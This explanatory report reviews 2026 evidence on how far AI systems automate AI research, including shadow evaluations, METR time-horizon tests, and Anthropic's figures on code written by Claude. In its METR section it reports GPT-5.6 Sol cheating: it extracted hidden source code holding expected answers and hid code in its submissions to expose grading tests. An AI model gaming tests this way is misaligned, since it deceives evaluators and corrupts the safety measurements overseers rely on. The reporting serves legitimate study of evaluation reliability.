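In the summer of 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tried a method they call shadow evaluation. The group was led from Princeton University and had co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper and works on that question without seeing the paper. The paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have memorized the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

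The group used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about whether a language model's "persona", its stable habits, breaks down into separate traits that researchers can control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was about how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data make the model less accurate, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

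Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a scaffold (software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools and files). Each agent had six days, full web access, $3,000 to spend on its own use of the model, and a separate computing budget. It could also ask several AI reviewers for feedback. The experimenters stepped in three times: to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a rewrite because the papers were so hard to follow.

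The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

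The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, all without human help apart from the one bug fix. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators who knew the setup well, and nearly all who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

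### What went wrong

The agents began with good ideas, and both reviewers said the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. Problems began when early experiments failed. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, mostly based on results from small or artificial datasets. It had more than 100 hours left, but it never tried a fundamentally different approach and wrote a paper arguing that the alarm it had been looking for was impossible. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

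Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor judgment about what counts as publishable research, a lack of creative problem-solving, and a failure to backtrack. Some of their co-authors prefer to call it a failure of reasoning, or say that the agents became locked into an early belief. The logs show what the agents did but aren't enough to determine which description is right.

Feedback didn't help much either. The AI reviewers found many of the same problems as the human experts, and an agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, even after repeated revisions. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one. If they can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers, and the weakness might not last long.

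The agents also managed their resources badly. Neither spent even half of its $3,000, although both could check their balance at any time and were told to use the money. They acknowledged rules about exploration early on but later ignored them. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have meant rejection without review at NeurIPS.

### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues chose them. The reviewers were co-authors of the evaluation, had already answered the questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Some members of the core team have also said publicly that they think runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. They disclosed this, recruited collaborators who disagreed with them, and released the reviews and much of the underlying material. Bias is probably a bigger concern for the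 explanation of why the agents failed than for the verdict, because other experts can check the specific defects in the papers.

To test whether OpenClaw was to blame for the result, the team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The new agent did better than the earlier run in that it found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, but it still made no original contribution. It also had the opposite problem with money, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. The lack of an original contribution therefore doesn't seem to be specific to OpenClaw, at least for one of the two questions.

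Time is a harder objection to answer. The original authors had worked for months and used far more computing power, and no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the reviewers complained about the quality of the experiments, not the quantity. That is a good reason to think more time would not have saved these papers, but it doesn't show how a good doctoral student would have done in a week. The instructions also required a paper, with no option to report failure, which may have pushed the agents towards negative results.

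A later test uses an objective score instead of reviewers' opinions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published on 9 October 2026, reports early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which measures whether agents can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they have never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt by recent frontier models achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This result covers only one technique, but it is consistent with the rejections.

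The results' implications for the pace of AI progress depend on how much of that progress needs open-ended research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect agents to bring quick gains wherever success is easy to verify, such as in making existing systems more efficient, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress. In their more cautious paper with Kirgis and others, the team says it doesn't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended work. If AI companies can get most of their improvements by raising measurable scores, it matters less that agents write bad papers.

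### One model, three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and reviews companies' risk claims without payment from them, tested GPT-5.6 Sol the same summer. It measured the model's time horizon, a metric METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, and usually a smaller share of longer ones.

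GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

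| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

In working time, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks, and 11,400 hours is more than five years. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

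The figures differ so much because the model was near the top of the test's range. To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. This works well when a model solves most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks up to a day's work in length, the crossing point depends on a handful of very long tasks.

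Suppose there are ten of these tasks, and the model solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gives a rate of 60%, but from only five tasks. The way cheating is scored alone moves the rate from below 50% to above it, and can move the estimated horizon from below the length of those tasks to far beyond it.

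No scoring rule fully corrects for cheating. Counting it as failure probably understates a model's ability, since the model might also have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for the wrong skill. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so part of any difference between two models' time horizons may come from the prompts.

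In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to hide or misrepresent results. In their repeat run, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. One possible reason for the difference is that METR's tasks contained hidden tests and answers to exploit, while a paper written for a human expert offers fewer shortcuts.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. It based these judgments on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together they suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

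This was a reasonable conclusion, because automating all of AI research is much harder than completing long software tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt at the question about tables supports the conclusion. But the benchmark scores came from the developer, and a long-term trend is weak evidence against a sudden departure from it. Both the time horizon and this way of correcting for its faults might fail to show a large jump by a model.

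### What the tests say about OpenAI's intern

The shadow evaluations and InnovationEval set a much higher standard than OpenAI's definition of an intern, which requires only well-defined tasks under human direction. In both, agents worked on an open problem without human direction, and their results were compared with the work of professional researchers. They are therefore better tests of the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 than of the intern. The result most relevant to the intern is that agents handled the engineering, which is a point in OpenAI's favour.

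METR's tasks are closer to the definition because they are well defined and have a known length. But the result is least informative for tasks that take the "few days" specified in the definition. Twenty-four hours of work is more than twice the 11.3-hour estimate and about a third of the 71-hour one, and it lies inside both intervals. METR also measured what the model could do alone on software tasks, while OpenAI's intern has a person to direct it.

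METR's test and both shadow evaluations used models released before GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was already running Astra-class models internally in August, before it declared that it had reached its goal. The rise in OpenAI's own success rates since March suggests that test results can go out of date quickly.

### Public models and internal ones

In July OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document on the model's safety and abilities, published the same month, doesn't mention this. The claim is compatible with their own result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because an agent can write a terrible paper alone and still be very useful under the conditions at OpenAI. There, the model could use the company's code and computing power to work on a problem that researchers had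 already chosen, and they could correct it when it went wrong.

A public model's failure in an outside test doesn't refute a company's claim about an unreleased model, which may be newer, have better tools or receive more help. The failure may be weak evidence against the claim if the two models are similar. A success is more informative, because if a public model can complete three-day research tasks for outside testers, the company's best internal model can very probably do at least as much. Outside tests can therefore show that AI research is at least partly automated, but they can't put an upper limit on how much of it a company has automated.

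The gap between public and internal models was large in 2026. METR's later investigation of Anthropic's research found that unreleased models accounted for much of the recent speed-up there. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still make a case that the pace of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

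Safeguards can widen the gap between what a company can test and what outsiders can. Anthropic deliberately limited what its Fable 5 model could do in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test the company's strongest model. Running the same evaluation on the public version would have measured the restrictions as well as the model.

Another approach is to look for the results of automated research. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a METR note from 14 August 2026, compared rates of discovery in several fields. The discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply, but the discovery of optimizations, arguably the category closest to AI research, had not changed dramatically. The note covers only public discoveries, and AI companies have an obvious reason to keep some discoveries secret, such as cheaper ways to train their models. METR thought it quite plausible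 that the companies were making discoveries they did not disclose.

Reports from the companies don't yet fill this gap. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, found no systematic reporting from the leading companies on how much of their research AI does or how many improvements began as an AI's idea. It added that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, though a company might not announce such a system because it would be commercially valuable. Perrigo's TIME article that month, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026), described the work on self-improving AI in similar terms.

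AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, describes slightly more advanced automation. In some projects, AI systems now propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR reported in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. It also concluded that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looked much more promising for detecting risks from misaligned AI than the usual practice of testing one model when it is released. Regular assessments would also help with checking claims about automated research, because a company may use a model internally for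 months before releasing it.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR said both sides understood the review to be about confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

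## Anthropic's forecasts and its figures on work done by Claude

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and the company wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The first deadline passed in September 2025, and the period given in the second forecast has just begun. Anthropic has since published a lot of data on how much of its own work Claude does, and some of it is relevant to both forecasts.

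### Ninety per cent of which code

Amodei made the code forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it within twelve months, although programmers would still have to specify the overall design. The forecast has a number and a date, but Amodei did not say whose code it covered. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took it to mean all the code anyone produces.

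The forecast failed on that reading. After six months, The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. A contributor to the forum thread *Dario Amodei: "In 3 to 6 months…"* also marked it false and objected to counting lines of code at all, since a simple script can generate a great many.

In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research tried a more charitable reading of the forecast, that Amodei meant the code at Anthropic. Just over seven months after the forecast, Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about half of the code the company merged into its shared codebases. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The share for the whole company was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one also counted scripts run once and thrown away.

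Amodei was more generous in his assessment, telling Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei replied that it did "on many teams", though "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first answer. Greenblatt concluded that Amodei's off-the-cuff figures deserve little trust, and that Anthropic should publish the share in a formal document and explain what it counts.

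Greenblatt also estimated the size of the miss. "Three to six months" suggests a best guess of about four and a half months, and so perhaps a 65% chance of success within six, which leaves 35% for the failure that occurred. Forecasters sometimes compare such predictions in bits, and a forecaster gains one bit over a rival by giving the actual outcome twice as much probability. Greenblatt, who had expected Amodei to be wrong, claimed a little over one bit, which corresponds to putting the chance of failure slightly above 70%. This is a modest win, and a forecaster who says 65% should be wrong about a third of the time. Greenblatt was more worried that Amodei had not admitted the miss.

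In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It reports that Claude's measured share of merged code in May was more than 80%. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that its leaders had been saying "90% or more" because their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the measured share covers only lines merged to production. Anthropic also calls the lower figure conservative, because it cannot trace all of Claude's lines and because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. The Decoder still put "over 90" in its headline.

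An invented example shows how much the choice of denominator can change the result. Suppose Anthropic's engineers merge 1,000 lines and the company can attribute 820 to Claude, or 82%. If 80 of the other lines came from automatic tools and the company excludes them, Claude's share rises to 820 out of 920, or 89%. If the company instead keeps those lines and also counts 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts, 980 of them by Claude, the share is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%. In all three cases, Claude contributed the same 820 lines to the shared codebase.

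So Amodei's forecast was wrong about the date, probably by a lot for code in general. For merged code at Anthropic, it was off by months rather than years. Greenblatt guessed in October 2025 that reaching 90% would take nine to fifteen months from the original forecast, and a conservative count of more than 80% after fourteen months fits that guess fairly well. The more ambitious forecast that AI would write essentially all code by March 2026 was probably false for merged code as well, but Amodei had said only that this "may" happen.

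### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei defined powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, and would work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A system might meet the intelligence criterion well before it could work alone for weeks.

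Anthropic has stated the forecast with varying confidence, as Greenblatt showed in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. In his essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a blog post about that submission, the company wrote much more firmly that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to Amodei's essay, which makes a much weaker claim. Only the blog post's wording is definite enough for events to count against it. Greenblatt treated it as a probability of about 50% and noted that Clark had confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held a similar view.

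To make the forecast testable, Greenblatt inferred what such a system would be able to do. It could run AI research with virtually no human help, do the remote part of scientific research at most companies in most fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. AI research should be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies. Greenblatt put the chance that the forecast comes true at about 6%, mainly because progress would have to be much faster than existing trends suggest.

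Anthropic had published no forecasts for the months in between, except about code, so Greenblatt worked out what the world would have to look like in those months if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027. He set the dates by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | About an hour and a half of human work |
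| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | Full or nearly full automation | Virtually all |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three or four times slower than this, so that December 2026 would look like the row for March.

Greenblatt's forecast was too slow. In spring 2026, Greenblatt's low-confidence guess was that AI was speeding up research engineering at Anthropic by about 1.75 times. This almost matched the fast timeline and was the level Greenblatt had predicted for the end of the year. The trend in METR's time horizons, which Greenblatt had used as evidence for slower progress, pointed to 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR credited Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model that spring, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

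Anthropic may still have been too optimistic. It reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any measured area of its AI research in August 2026, about four months before research engineering would be almost fully automated under the timeline. As of December 2026, the forecast is unresolved, with almost seven months left before Greenblatt's cut-off. In May, Axios reported Clark's forecast of a "60%+" chance that AI would train its successor by the end of 2028. The 2028 date may mean that Clark had come to expect such systems later, but "60%+" has no stated upper limit, so it could also fit the old view.

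### Eight times the code, four times the output

*When AI builds itself* reports that code merged per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024. This is the article's best-known figure, and it overstates the gain in productivity, as Anthropic warned, but the trend is informative. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. The article is slightly inconsistent about the baseline, because its opening compares the eightfold figure with 2021 to 2025, which includes a year when output was already rising.

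The figures for quantity and share suggest that Claude writes more than the measured 80%. If an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 now merges 800, and Claude wrote 80% of them, 160 lines have some other source. Engineers with excellent coding agents are unlikely to type 60% more code by hand than they did before. More likely, many of those lines are Claude's but not recorded as such, or come from automatic tools, as the footnote allows.

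Anthropic also gives an example of work that would not have happened without AI. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Since nobody was going to spend four years on it, the company gained only the value of the fixes, which may be much less than the value of four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, who also reported getting a lot more done, including tasks they had previously neglected.

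In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much AI increased their output. The median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic said the true figure was probably somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

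Anthropic had already mentioned a fourfold gain when it introduced Mythos Preview, but did not make clear what it meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, another post by Greenblatt, separates several possible meanings. The strongest is that Anthropic would do equally well without any AI tools if every technical employee worked, thought and held meetings four times faster. A weaker one, which gives full credit for work of little value, is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Another is that AI is worth as much as having four times the staff, which is closer to the headcount question that OpenAI asked its researchers. Having four times the staff is less valuable than a fourfold gain in speed because larger teams have to divide the work and coordinate.

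Greenblatt thought an uplift of four in the strongest sense very unlikely, guessed about 1.55, and explained why the difference matters. In Greenblatt's rough model,

speed of AI research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If staff work four times faster and computing power stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times faster. Greenblatt attributes around two thirds of AI progress to such research and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. If staff work 1.55 times faster, the same calculation gives less than 1.2.

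The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for staff, and with those values a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by between 1.3 and 2.1 times. Anthropic, using a much more conservative model, estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 if it observed 4. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of about 5.3 would be enough.

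These models became more important in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that progress there had roughly doubled. If AI's help to staff explained the entire increase, Greenblatt's formula would imply an uplift of about five, the level that the fast timeline required for September. METR attributed most but not all of the increase to AI, so the implied uplift is lower, perhaps three or four, but still far above 1.55. Either uplift rose a great deal after the spring or the formula is wrong, and quite possibly both are true. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

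### How well people judge their own uplift

The main reason to doubt the poll is a randomized trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

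The slowdown result is out of date because the tools dated from early 2025. Results from a follow-up that METR described in February 2026 pointed towards a speed-up. METR did not trust the size of the effect, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld tasks they might have had to do without it. Such trials become harder to run as the tools improve, so companies may have to rely more on self-reports when the answers matter most.

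The developers' error in judging their own speed is still relevant. They thought they had worked about 1.25 times as fast, but METR measured about 0.84 times, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their median of 4 would fall to about 2.7. The factor need not be the same for different people using much better tools, but even an error of that size would leave a large gain. In May, METR (2026) again cited the difficulty of getting calibrated answers when it reviewed a separate sixteen-person survey at Anthropic.

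Self-reports may be more reliable as evidence of change. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic employees were saying in autumn 2025 that Claude sped them up by 20 to 40%. If people always exaggerate to the same degree, the exaggeration cancels out in a comparison between years, and a rise in the reported speedup from about 1.3x to 4x is too big to dismiss. But the comparison requires asking the same question each time, which a company could easily do by repeating a fixed survey every quarter.

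### Two contests against human researchers

Some of Anthropic's other figures come from tasks that both people and Claude have attempted. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

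In the footnote, Anthropic says that the size of the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that no one should read it as a speed-up of real training. It recommends comparing models with each other and with the human on the same code. Even in this comparison, multiples make late gains look large. If the original code takes 100 minutes, a threefold speed-up cuts that to 33 minutes and a 52-fold speed-up cuts it to just under 2. Opus 4 had therefore already removed two thirds of the running time. The last half hour was probably much harder to remove than the first, so the result is impressive, but it does not mean Claude has become 17 times as useful.

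The other contest was a safety project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method's score is the share it closes of the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80% on some test, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the real gap in roughly a week, and a group of Claude agents closed 97%.

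The agents worked for a cumulative 800 hours, while two people working ordinary weeks would put in around 80, so the result is a poor test of whether agents or people do better per hour. The agents were cheap, though, using about $18,000 worth of computing, or about $22 an hour. Anthropic says that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents designed all the experiments.

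Claude's agents succeeded at a different kind of task from the one in the evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, where human experts rejected two papers. The agents in that study had an open question and had to work out for themselves what a good answer would look like. Claude's agents were trying to raise a score, and could tell after each experiment whether they had. This may be why their results transferred imperfectly to larger models, since a method can become very good at raising a particular score without being equally good at the underlying problem. Favaro and Clark argue that most progress in AI consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with big new ideas coming years apart. If they are right, agents that excel when there is a score can take over much of the work even if they never write a good paper.

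### When Claude's next step was better

To study judgement rather than execution, Anthropic looked at real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the human's. It favoured the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases and the one from Mythos Preview in 64%.

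With 129 moments, chance alone could move the 64% by about eight points in either direction. The selection of moments is a larger problem, because the human made a poor choice at every one, so a sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. Anthropic acknowledges this and presents the test as a way to compare models over time. In a footnote, it reports that Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time on a separate set of 127 moments at which the human's next step had been strong.

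Readers can combine the two results. Let p be the share of decisions at which the human goes astray, and suppose that every decision resembles one set or the other. Claude then wins

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of all decisions. This exceeds one half only if p is greater than 0.30/0.44, or about 68%. Researchers who chose badly more than two thirds of the time would not get much done. If they go astray at a quarter of their decisions, Claude wins 31% overall, and if they do so at a tenth, it wins 24%.

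The calculation is crude, because Anthropic chose its moments from the extremes and many ordinary decisions fall in between. It also assumes that a laboratory has to leave every choice to Claude or every choice to the human. In practice a researcher can read Claude's suggestion and ignore it. An adviser who is usually worse than the researcher can still be very helpful if the adviser is often right when the researcher is wrong and the researcher can recognize the better idea.

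Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased towards AI. A judge that always preferred the model would have given it far more than 20%, so the check rules out a crude bias but not a milder one. Bias could also affect Anthropic's figure for Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks, because a Claude judge decides whether each session clearly succeeded without corrections. That rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI's agents, working alone, had a 35% success rate in October on tasks of four to eight hours, but the companies sort their tasks differently, so the two rates can't be used to judge which company has the better agents.

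### What it means for Claude to "lead" 26% of research

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September. "Leads" is the name of a level on a scale, so Campbell (2026) was right to keep it in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

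The scale, which runs from 0 to 5, is Epoch AI's, and OpenAI did not use it for its own figures. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means level 4, where AI does most of the task and a person supervises. By August, 26% of the work had reached that level, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, though level 3 still involves close human direction. None was at level 5, which is full autonomy. At level 4 a person still sets the task, although the word "leads" suggests that Claude decides what to investigate.

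Altman and Pachocki left a lot open when they wrote of "a significant fraction" of research done by AI. By Anthropic's index, AI did 26% of the company's research in August if "done by AI" means level 4, and more than 90% if it means level 3.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months was rapid, but a scale with steps can exaggerate a change. Suppose Claude did 45% of a certain kind of task in February and 55% in August. Because it now completes "most" of the task, that ten-point improvement can move all the work of that kind up a level. Conversely, large improvements within a level can leave the index unchanged. Publishing the change in the average rating next to the share at each level would help to distinguish these cases.

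Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Anthropic called the index a prototype and built it from internal records, including Slack messages. Such records probably describe the work better than counts of code do, since staff discuss plans and failures in them, but they overrepresent whatever staff write down. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work produced by AI.

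Anthropic published two other kinds of measurement with the index, and they cover some of what Chan and colleagues had asked companies to disclose. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work, or about 12% counting only research driven by AI. Anthropic cautioned that some safety research needs a lot of human time and little computing. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any moment on its most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. That low rate could mean that the agents rarely tried anything harmful or that the monitor missed a lot. To find out which, someone would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor stopped.

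Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor these metrics from inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessment staff's. To check the 26% figure, they could rate a random sample of tasks from the same records without seeing the company's ratings. If the two sets of ratings differed by even one level on many tasks, the share that Claude "leads" could change by tens of percentage points.

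## METR's review of Anthropic's sixteen-person survey

Earlier in 2026, METR used internal documents to check one of Anthropic's claims about automated research. The claim comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which presents the company's case for how dangerous its models were at the time. Anthropic published the report in February under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which safeguards it needs at each level of AI capability. The report covers four kinds of catastrophe, and Anthropic rated the risk of one of them, in which AI automates research and development, as "very low".

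Anthropic's best guess was that, of the threats, automated research is the most likely to transform the world, because sudden progress in weapons or in AI itself could upset the balance of power between countries. The argument for "very low" depends on the model's abilities. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was "not at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating research in AI or other key fields. The same report's opening summary makes the stronger claim that the model was "far from" that point.

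### Why Anthropic asked its staff

To support a claim that a model can't replace junior researchers, companies usually point to tests that it fails. If Claude can't do something every junior researcher can do, it can't replace them. But a model may pass the test and still be unable to do the job, and the test then no longer supports the claim, even though the claim is still true.

By February, Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's tests. It scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal suite of research problems. On another suite it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided that above 0.6 it could no longer rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. The model solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 hard problems in a public software set, just below the cutoff of half. The pace of improvement across Anthropic's models looked steady, but the company had low confidence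 in that estimate.

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether better tools and scaffolding could turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher (L4 in its grading) within three months. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces long extracts from the system card, the document Anthropic publishes with each new model. In them, Anthropic wrote that its decision "rests primarily" on this survey and called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, thought that relying on the survey went against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy.

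At first, eleven people thought a replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job. Some of the last five had also given answers that were hard to reconcile with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The risk report gives only the final result, that "none of the participants" believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

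### Nine objections

METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in May. It originally raised nine issues, rating five significant and four minor. Most were about the survey.

The lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% gave the same answer as someone who put it at zero, so METR concluded that the answers fit any level of risk in that range. thezvi had made a similar objection when the model came out, arguing that Anthropic needed to rule the capability out and that even a 10% chance was too high. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage. Anthropic has a partial defence, since a model that could replace one junior researcher would still be some way from automating a whole field. The chance of full automation must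 therefore be lower than the chance the survey asked about, but we can't tell from the answers how much lower.

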